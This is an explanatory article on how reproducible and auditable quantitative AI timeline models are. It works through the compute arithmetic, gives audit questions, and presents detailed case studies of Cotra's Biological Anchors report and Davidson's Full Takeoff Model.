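# Reproducibility and Auditability of Quantitative AI Timeline Models

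## What an AI timeline model is and what it takes to check one

An AI timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs into a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for a milestone in artificial intelligence. The milestone varies by model and might be, for example, when AI will write all of a company's software or when it will do most human work. The inputs are figures on computing power, software improvement, economic growth or the measured abilities of existing AI systems.

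Prediction markets and surveys of researchers also produce such dates, but they show little of the reasoning. If a modeller has published the steps of a model, a reader who finds its answer implausible can check them for errors. Individual outsiders have done this for several models, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found no systematic outside testing of the most influential ones.

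### The core calculation

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, still shows fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

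Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes it to better algorithms, data and training techniques. To put hardware and software on one scale, modellers multiply physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year, and call the product effective compute. If a training run uses ten times the FLOP of a base-year run, and its methods need a fifth as many FLOP for the same performance, it has fifty times the effective compute.

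The remaining ingredient is the training requirement, the effective compute that a modeller assumes is enough to train an AI that reaches the milestone. If effective compute stands at E today and grows by a factor g each year, it will be E × gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the training requirement R and solving for t gives the formula at the core of most compute-based models:

years to the milestone = log(R / E) / log(g)

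Take Grok 4 as today's frontier and today as the base year, so that E is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiply Epoch AI's fivefold growth in compute by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms (a round number, for illustration only), and g is 15. A training requirement of 10³³ FLOP is then two million times what developers have now, and the formula gives 5.4 years. Other choices give these waiting times, in years:

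| Training requirement | Growth 15× a year | Growth 5× a year | Growth 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.8 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 10³³ FLOP | 5.4 | 9.0 | 20.9 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 7.9 | 13.3 | 30.9 |

A thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by about two and a half years at the fastest growth rate and ten years at the slowest. This helps explain Sarma and colleagues' remark that modest changes in estimates about the brain can shift some forecasts by decades. By the arithmetic above, shifts that large can happen only if growth slows considerably before the milestone.

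Modellers often let growth slow, because spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. They then replace the formula with a year-by-year calculation that stops when effective compute passes the requirement. If AI systems speed up AI research, each year's growth also depends on the effective compute that developers have already reached, so the modeller has to simulate the path step by step. To express uncertainty, modellers commonly use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they replace single numbers with ranges, draw values from them at random thousands of times, and report the spread of the resulting dates.

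### Families of model

The models differ mainly in what they base the distance to the milestone on. Biological anchors models base it on biology. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, started from estimates of the human brain's computation and arrived at a median date of around 2050. The brain estimates span orders of magnitude, and the step from "as much compute as a brain" to "as capable as a person" is an assumption.

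Other compute-based models also compare the supply of compute with the requirement, but model one of the two differently. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 adds a feedback loop in which AI automates part of AI research. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates the requirement without a biological reference point.

Economic growth models work with output, capital and labour. Some fit a curve to the past growth of the world economy and project it forward. The curve does not include AI, so deriving an AI date from it requires a further assumption about what would cause the growth. Others, such as Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, simulate how investment in AI automates work and how the extra output pays for more investment.

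Another approach extrapolates from what AI systems can already do instead of from inputs such as compute. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The core formula works here too, with task length in place of compute. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at that pace. The result depends on which horizon the modeller judges to be the milestone, much as a compute-based date depends on the training requirement.

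### What "reproducible" can mean

Researchers use "reproducibility" to mean several different things. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers into eight topics that had all been called reproducibility, and *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) also finds researchers using the same terms for distinct concepts. The typology in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) applies well to timeline models.

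Dreber and Johannesson define computational reproducibility as the extent to which the original data and code yield the original results. For a timeline model, testing this means downloading the spreadsheet or script, running it and comparing the dates with the published ones. Recreate reproducibility is the extent to which an outsider can get the results from the information in the paper without the original code, the exact dataset or both. Robustness reproducibility is the extent to which the results survive "alternative plausible analytical decisions on the same data". They use "replicability" for tests on new data.

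A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a script might return 2031 on every computer, but a programmer who rebuilds it from the written description might get 2034 because the description omits a cap on spending. A statistician who fits a different, equally sensible curve to the same data might get 2045.

Most of what outsiders do with timeline models is either reproduction or reanalysis. A reproduction is a run of the original code and data that gives the published result. A reanalysis is an outsider's recalculation with corrected code, new data, different parameters or a different structure. A failed attempt at reproduction means that something is broken or missing, but if a reanalysis with new data moves the forecast date, the model may be working correctly, because forecasts should change with new evidence.

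The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a US expert committee, expects a reproduction to match the original result nearly bit for bit in many cases. A Monte Carlo model will not meet that standard unless its author fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draws. A shift of a few weeks in the median between runs is not a concern.

Auditability is how far an outsider can trace each published number back to its code, data, source or named judgement. A reproducible model is not necessarily auditable, since a program may return the same date every time from forty constants that nobody has explained. A spreadsheet with a note beside every cell is easy to audit even if a software update has broken half its formulas. The National Academies observe that researchers make many decisions about data and parameter settings that can affect a study's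 results, and that most researchers do not use the tools that would record them. Gundersen, in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, counts up to 42 types of choice that an author may need to document, and wants the reasons for them documented too.

### Reproducible and wrong

A model can be auditable and exactly reproducible and still be wrong. Leek and Peng (2015) note in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* that a data analysis can be reproducible despite omitted variables, poor design or missing data. They compare reproducibility to quicker diagnosis of a disease because it helps others find flawed analyses but does not stop researchers from producing them.

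For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had teams of researchers recheck 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in roughly a quarter of the studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled main variables. When the teams reanalysed the same data using other reasonable choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

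These figures probably make research as a whole look more reliable than it is. The journals enforce their sharing rules, and most of them employ an editor to check the files before publication. Many authors also left out their raw data or the code that cleaned it, so the teams could not look for errors there. Reproduction rates can be very low without enforced sharing rules. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt to check 54 macroeconomics papers, in which the investigators obtained data and code for nine and reproduced two. AI timeline models mostly appear as web reports, without a journal's data editor, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in them.

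Timeline models are also hard to check because nobody can compare a forecast date with the outcome until the milestone arrives or the date passes without it. An economist's estimate, by contrast, usually concerns something that has already happened, and someone can collect more data on it.

### Testing a forecast before its date

In the meantime, outsiders can find out which inputs most affect the result by running a sensitivity analysis, which varies each input and records how far the answer moves. The example above assumes a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and fifteenfold growth. Varying compute growth across Epoch AI's confidence interval, from fourfold to sixfold, changes the waiting time from 5.8 years to 5.0. Varying the requirement a thousandfold in each direction changes it from 2.8 years to 7.9. Better data on chip purchases would barely improve this forecast, because it depends almost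 entirely on the requirement. Varying one input at a time can mislead because inputs interact. In the table, the same thousandfold change in the requirement shifts the waiting time about four times as much at twofold growth as at fifteenfold, so a careful analyst also varies inputs together.

The two inputs also differ in how their values are obtained. Compute growth is a measured parameter, which Epoch AI derives from records of training runs, and someone else could repeat the count. The training requirement is a judged parameter, a number that the author chose on the strength of arguments. Modellers cannot avoid judged parameters when they write about machines that do not exist yet, but a code check can only confirm that the program used the number its author entered, not that the number is right. Sarma and colleagues note that the output of Davidson's model depends mostly on uncertain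 parameters for how far and how fast AI automates research. They also report a critic's concern that models based on the brain may do little to change the views of people who start with different beliefs about the key parameters.

A parameter set by judgment can look minor and still change the forecast substantially. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is superexponential, and the time to reach month-long tasks falls from 52 months to 38. The doubling times also add up to a finite total, so the horizon passes every length within 70 months.

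Another test is a backcast, which runs a model backwards in time to see whether it matches what has already happened. For example, running fivefold annual growth back five years from Grok 4 in 2025 puts the largest training run of 2020 near 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which an analyst can check. Agreement would prove little here, because Epoch AI derived the growth rate from much the same records. A backcast is more informative when it tests something the author did not fit the model to. A model in which AI greatly accelerates research in 2027 also implies some acceleration in 2024, and an analyst can check whether anyone observed it. Even a good match leaves room for doubt, because exponential and superexponential curves may fit the same past and still give forecasts that differ by years.

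### Eight questions for any timeline model

1. Is the code public? A spreadsheet counts if its formulas are visible. The National Academies also want authors to release the input data, the methods and the computational environment, meaning the software on which the code depends.

2. Does it still run? Software libraries change and links go dead. Raff and colleagues treat this as a topic of its own, maintainability, and 13% of the papers they surveyed had it as their main concern.

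3. Are the parameters sourced? Each number should lead to a dataset, a publication or a person who says "this is my estimate" and gives a reason.

4. Is the data fixed to a version? In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its reasons included results from newly evaluated AI systems and a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon data. Without a record of both versions, an outsider could not separate progress in AI from a change in the measuring instrument.

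5. Does the write-up match the code? Brodeur and colleagues found studies whose code used a different statistical model or estimator from the one in the article. Rerunning the code does not expose this. Somebody has to read the code and the text side by side.

6. Do the decisive inputs carry uncertainty? An author may put ranges on a dozen minor inputs and leave the number that sets the date fixed. The output will look like an honest probability distribution and be much too narrow.

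7. Who reviewed it before release? Comments from colleagues on a draft are a different thing from an independent inspection of the code. Even at journals, according to Brodeur and colleagues, reviewers rarely see the underlying data and code.

8. What did reanalysis change? The answer needs a size, in years where possible, and a cause. Correcting a bug may move a median by two months while a new judgement about the training requirement moves it by ten years, and of the two only the bug shows that the original authors made a mistake.

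## Biological Anchors (2020): a public spreadsheet and one weak parameter

Cotra (2020) released the best-known compute-based model, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, as a draft in shared online documents. The model, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts transformative AI (TAI) by estimating when an AI developer could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her answer was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) judged that date about twenty years too late and traced most of the error to one parameter. Because Cotra released her files and documented the sources of her numbers, outsiders can trace the parameter to its source and check how much of the error it explains.

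### Six ways to count a brain

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much compute went into producing one. Two of her six anchors count this compute directly. The lifetime anchor covers one person from birth to age 32, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, her central estimate for the brain, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Her median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative, which it was not. The evolution anchor covers all nervous systems since the first neurons, on the assumption that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm.

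The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and estimate how much training a machine of that speed would need. Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute the machine uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the size of the neural network, counted in adjustable numbers. K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples, which grows with P at a rate Cotra took from machine learning theory and experiments. H is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. It might be a second for a program that predicts the next word, or years for one that has to learn abilities that pay off only over a long time.

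Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand. The genome anchor uses a long horizon but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model. The last two columns give Cotra's assumptions about how far algorithmic progress will lower each requirement.

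| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (1 to 10³ seconds) | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon (10³ to 10⁶ seconds) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
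| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% | – | – |

Cotra's own text gives 10³¹ for the short horizon and 10³⁸ for the long one, each a factor of ten away from Epoch AI's figure. In the formula, the midpoints of successive horizon ranges are a factor of a thousand apart, so a medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ implies 3 × 10³¹ for the short horizon and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long. Cotra and Epoch AI appear to have rounded each of these two numbers in opposite directions.

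The estimate of the brain's speed rests on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, who judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does. Cotra multiplied this by ten to get F, to allow for how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed. She also used Carlsmith's figures for how often synapses fire, and human speaking and reaction speeds, to estimate how many times a second the network would run. From that she set P at about a thirtieth of F, or 3 × 10¹⁴. Because P is proportional to F, if the number of training examples grows in proportion to P, a brain estimate ten times too high makes the requirement a hundred times too high.

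### From the requirement to a date

On the supply side, Cotra expected developers to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that sum to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years until it levelled off after a millionfold drop.

These figures imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That is very close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ for a forecast made five years earlier.

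Under the medium-horizon anchor alone, the median compute requirement in 2025 is 7.5 × 10⁷ times what developers can afford, a gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude. Each year, spending grows by a factor of 1.41, falling prices add a factor of 1.32, and better algorithms add another 1.41. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year and closes the gap in about 19 years, around 2044.

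Cotra's spreadsheet does this for the whole distribution of requirements and calculates the probability that the requirement is affordable in each year. According to Epoch AI, that probability is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. The median is later than 2044 partly because Cotra put more weight on requirements above the medium-horizon anchor than below it, and partly because spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s. She rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overstated the chance of an early date because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She thought it understated the chance over the long run, when researchers may find approaches that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

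### The files

Cotra (2020) released the biological anchors report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that it might well contain errors and asked people not to circulate the key graphs without the rest of the report. The text is in four Google documents, and the appendices are in a fifth. A Python notebook builds the distribution of requirements, and a template spreadsheet turns the distribution into dates. Cotra also shared copies of the spreadsheet filled in with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive settings. The other files are a second notebook on compute prices, with its data, and a spreadsheet that extrapolates the data and compute used in training.

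This is a generous release by the standards of the field. The spreadsheet imports the distribution into a separate tab, so a user can change the weights, spending or prices without editing code, though changing the shape of an anchor requires editing the notebook. The template gives all six anchors equal weight and the same two-year halving time, so it does not represent Cotra's forecast. Anyone who wants to reproduce her 2052 figure has to start from the best-guess copy.

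Part 1 of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* was still online in May 2026, and the template still opens in a browser. The notebooks may no longer run, because Google Colab, which hosts them, replaces its software libraries over time. Nobody appears to have published a recent test. There is also no fixed version to test against, since Cotra reserved the right to edit the documents substantially.

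Readers also had to wait for some of the reviews. David Roodman, an economist whose growth model is discussed later, reviewed the draft in April 2020, but his comments appeared in the public folder only in September 2022.

### A rate taken from image classifiers

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved roughly every 16 months.

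For a second opinion, Cotra relied on Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers. He summarised a 2013 survey of six other areas of computing as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail herself.

She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet but cannot yet do so for a transformative model, which might also need progress on several sub-problems at once. She saw "massive room for judgment" in this step and expected many readers to change it. Alexander reprints her note, which begins, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model.

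This documentation is better than most of what economists provide for their published estimates. A reader can separate the measured rate, a halving every 16 months or growth of 1.7 times a year, from the judgment-based adjustment that cut growth to between 1.2 and 1.4 times a year. But six classifiers on one task are weak evidence about frontier systems, and later measurements showed that the apparent rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

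### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so developers had roughly twelve orders of magnitude to cross before reaching a requirement in the middle of Cotra's range. Alexander compares two speeds for the crossing. He has Cotra expecting effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, against 10.7 times in a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. The core formula gives:

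12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Counted from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the slower speed and 2032 at the faster one.

Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. Cotra's published inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6 times a year, depending on the anchor. At those rates the crossing takes 28 to 34 years, and the resulting range of dates happens to include her model's 2052.

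Alexander blames algorithmic progress above all, since it ran at about 3 times a year instead of Cotra's 1.3 or so. Starting from her inputs for the medium-horizon anchor and changing one thing at a time gives a less lopsided picture:

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.6× | 28.5 |
| Algorithmic progress raised to 3× | 5.6× | 16.0 |
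| Physical compute raised to 3.6× | 5.1× | 17.0 |
| Both raised | 10.7× | 11.7 |

By this calculation, physical compute matters about as much as algorithms. Critics have blamed it less because Cotra's forecast for 2025 was nearly right. After 2025, her inputs slow the growth of compute to a factor of 1.9 per year, but Epoch AI's data show no slowdown so far.

The table also ignores the limits Cotra placed on algorithmic progress, which are decisive. Under the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic progress can reduce the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. At a threefold improvement per year, it reaches that limit in a little over six years. Hardware and spending must cover the remaining 4.9 orders of magnitude of the 2025 gap, which takes 18 years at 1.9 times a year. The date therefore moves only from 2044 to 2043, whereas without the limit it would move to about 2035. Someone who suspected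 in 2020 that algorithms were improving faster, and who changed only the halving time in the spreadsheet, could have concluded that this parameter hardly mattered for the model's most heavily weighted anchor. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close holds only if the correction covers both the rate and the limit.

### Single values where ranges belonged

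Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution more than twenty orders of magnitude wide, but used single values for algorithmic progress, spending and the price of compute. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from February 2022, objected that the final dates therefore did not reflect uncertainty about these three forecasts. The critic thought that fixing this would widen the distribution of dates and also shift it later, because the price of compute had recently been halving every three or four years instead of every two and a half. A commenter pointed out that a wider distribution also puts more probability on the years before 2030.

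Marius Hobbhahn, later of the safety research group Apollo Research, made the same complaint about single values in a 2022 review, but expected algorithmic progress to be faster than Cotra had assumed. The critics therefore disagreed about the direction of the error, and ranges would have covered both possibilities. If the halving time for algorithms is between nine months (Epoch AI's December 2022 estimate) and 3.5 years (Cotra's longest value), crossing the twelve orders of magnitude takes 18 to 34 years, with no limit on progress and her other inputs unchanged.

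Cotra did run a sensitivity analysis, using the conservative and aggressive spreadsheets. Alexander thinks a more formal analysis, with distributions on these inputs, might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial term. That seems right, provided the analyst also varied the limits.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She presented this as her personal view, not an output of the spreadsheet, so nobody can trace it cell by cell. She did publish her reasons, none of which was a new measurement of algorithmic progress. Most importantly, she now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, a lower bar that made short training horizons more plausible. She also corrected the hardware starting point. Hadshar recounts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the 2020 figure used an older chip, ignored the discounts large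 buyers get and assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's capacity when half had become realistic. Together, these corrections raised the estimate of compute per dollar almost tenfold. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a tenfold correction accounts for a little over two years, so most of the ten-year shift must have come from changed judgements.

### Whether the anchors mean anything

Other critics rejected more than the model's inputs. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of computing) would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for anything, even rerunning evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is still useful for calculating when developers will have enough compute. But he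 credited Nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and with noticing in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, dismissed the whole method in late 2021. He saw no reason why the computation done by brains or evolution should predict what an artificial system needs, and he expected a new approach to AI to overturn the calculation well before 2050. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, conceded most of the specific weaknesses sceptics had raised but defended the model as a way to set bounds. On that reading, the useful result is that compute will probably exceed even quite conservative estimates of the requirement this century. The LessWrong critic of February 2022 replied that the bound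 depends on the optimistic hardware forecast, and that under Cotra's conservative settings developers do not get close to the evolution anchor by 2100.

Alexander concluded in 2026 that compute had driven progress much as Cotra assumed and that no new paradigm had displaced it, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date. He also played down the importance of the strange anchors, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out and the estimates barely change without them.

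The weights support him on the median but not on the tails. With 30% of the probability below the medium-horizon anchor and 40% above it, the median falls at or near that anchor, and it would stay there even if the evolution anchor were a billion times larger. But the evolution anchor and the reserve for even larger requirements together hold a fifth of the probability, and they account for much of the 22% chance that the compute stays out of reach until after 2100.

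One critic of the retrospective objected that an average of estimates is only as good as the process that generates them, and that because this process counts nematodes, readers should be suspicious even of the anchors that look sensible. The same critic argued that "test-time compute", which lets a system do more calculation while it answers, was the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had treated it as too small to explain the error.

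Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write AI 2027, offered a different defence. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after its release, changing each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked what the model adds if it returns 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that working through it had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both points can be true. The structure was flexible enough to produce what now looks like a good answer, but a user in 2020 could not have worked out from the model alone which settings to choose.

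A more technical objection surfaced only after the retrospective. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on David Schneider-Joseph's comment about how Cotra estimated the gap between machines and the brain. She put it at about 2.5 orders of magnitude by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet the model uses the result as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and counts all further progress from that year. If the comparisons are not tied to a particular year, the starting point for algorithmic progress is arbitrary. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this for six years.

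### Reruns, but no replication

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to an outside rerun of the model. In its 2022 tournament on existential risks, about thirty superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, predicted compute prices, the cost of the largest training run and efficiency on ImageNet. Hadshar, writing with the institute, fed their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her training requirements unchanged. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

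Most of the forty years came from slower growth in spending, which the forecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, and slower falls in the price of compute. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years, though this figure was for ImageNet alone. Some of their inputs were soon wrong. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was already higher. The exercise is a reanalysis with new parameters. It shows that outsiders could use the spreadsheet, but it left the notebook and the anchors untouched.

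Ahuja and Schmidt examined one anchor, evolution, during a two-month mentorship programme in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a full independent replication, which would require rebuilding the distribution of requirements from the written description, connecting it to the three supply forecasts and checking whether the result is 2052.

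## The Full Takeoff Model (2023): the same code run with new data

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published through Open Philanthropy in 2023, removes that simplification. In his model, AI that can do part of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy brings forward the date when AI can do all of it. The median for that date was 2043. In 2025 John Croxton put newer figures into the model and got a date of about 2030. He reported his intermediate results, so readers can work out how much of the shift came from measurements and how much from judgement.

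### From a training requirement to a feedback loop

Davidson's milestone is AI that could "readily" automate all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first main part of the full text, explains that "readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, so 20% automation means automating tasks that accounted for a fifth of that year's pay for cognitive work.

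He started with the distribution of training requirements from Biological Anchors. He raised the requirements tenfold, because full automation is harder to achieve than transformative AI, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. His own best guess for the training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP.

A model with a feedback loop also needs a figure for partial automation. Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, but he considers anything from 10 to 10⁸ plausible. Comparisons of brain size suggest a gap of about 100, and the improvement from one GPT model to the next suggests about 100,000, though he calls this evidence weak.

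The effective compute in the largest training run is a product:

E = S × H × D

S is software, meaning the effective compute that each physical FLOP is worth. H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. Software and hardware improve with research:

S = a × Rʳ

Here R is all the software research done so far, r is the return to research, and a is a constant that sets the starting level. Hardware has an equation of the same form. Davidson fitted r to past data and got about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, so each doubling of cumulative software research gives 1.25 doublings of S.

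The loop comes from the way AI adds to research and production. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's technical summary, lists three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital (K), labour (L), effective compute (C), the level of automation (A) and total factor productivity (TFP), a multiplier for general efficiency. All three have the form that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, in which plenty of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Without capital, and with tasks of equal size, the form reduces to:

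Y = [x × M^ρ + (1 − x) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output compared with a world without AI, x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, M is AI's output on each of those tasks, and N is human output on each remaining task. The parameter ρ sets how much the remaining tasks limit total output, and the more negative it is, the tighter the bottleneck. People move to the remaining tasks, so N equals 1/(1 − x). If AI only matches human output per task, Y is also 1/(1 − x). If AI output is unlimited, Y is 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ, which is a cube at Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

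At each time step, the program calculates E, looks up what share of tasks an AI of that size can do, checks that there is enough compute to run the necessary copies, and calculates the new levels of production and research. Those levels determine S, H and D for the next step. Once AI can automate 6% of the economy, investors "wake up" and spending accelerates. With a gap of 10,000, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about twelve years if AI never helps and about five if it does.

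Davidson set the growth of investment by hand instead of deriving it from expected profits, and he left out delays between developing an AI and deploying it. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), adds costs for expanding capital quickly.

### A website in place of a spreadsheet

Davidson announced a draft in January 2023 in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI, which had written the code and run the simulations, launched an accompanying website, takeoffspeeds.com. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the site has a "playground" where visitors enter their own inputs and see the resulting graphs. It also has a mathematical description, two Monte Carlo analyses, a comparison of scenarios and a test of which parameters matter most.

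Cotra's spreadsheet could compare the supply of compute with the amount required because neither affected the other. In Davidson's model, supply in 2035 depends on how much work AI has automated by 2034, so changing any input means rerunning the whole simulation. The website let people who cannot program rerun it in a browser and read Davidson's reasons for each default value.

The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* is public on GitHub. It reads its inputs from a Google Sheet that users can copy and edit, and the instructions give a separate command for each published analysis. The repository's front page, however, carries this warning: "I don't recommend looking at the code right now." The repository has 692 commits and no numbered release.

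Without a fixed version, an outsider cannot resolve several small discrepancies between the public documents. Davidson's summary gives a median date of 2043 and a median takeoff of 2.9 years, while the technical description gives 2045 and 3.6 years. With 10,000 random draws, sampling error would move the median date by only a few months, so the inputs or the code must have differed. The summary states the 10³⁶ requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, but the website applies the same number to 2022 algorithms. In the summary, the random draws stay between the "conservative" and "aggressive" values of each parameter, but in the code's instructions those values are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The limit on how far unlimited AI could raise GDP without more capital is sixfold in one part of the report and fourfold in another.

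A further date, 2040, is the one most users of the website quote. It comes from a single run with Davidson's best-guess inputs.

The website still worked in early 2025, when Croxton used it. The code is still available to download, but nobody appears to have published an account of running it recently. The report is still online under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving.

### What readers found

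Making the model easy to run let people test their disagreements about it. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* gave five reasons to expect later dates and tested one of them in the playground. The test changed the "parallelisation penalty", an exponent that makes extra research effort count for less when people work at the same time. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo tried the same change and replied that it added two years with the aggressive settings and three with his own. The reviewer agreed that the five-year delay applied only to the best-guess settings. The new value was also extreme, since doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 7% at 0.1, compared with 62% at 0.7.

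Kokotajlo also noticed that the penalty's name did not match its mathematics. The penalty reduces the benefit of any increase in research output, even when AI makes each existing researcher twice as fast and no new researchers work in parallel.

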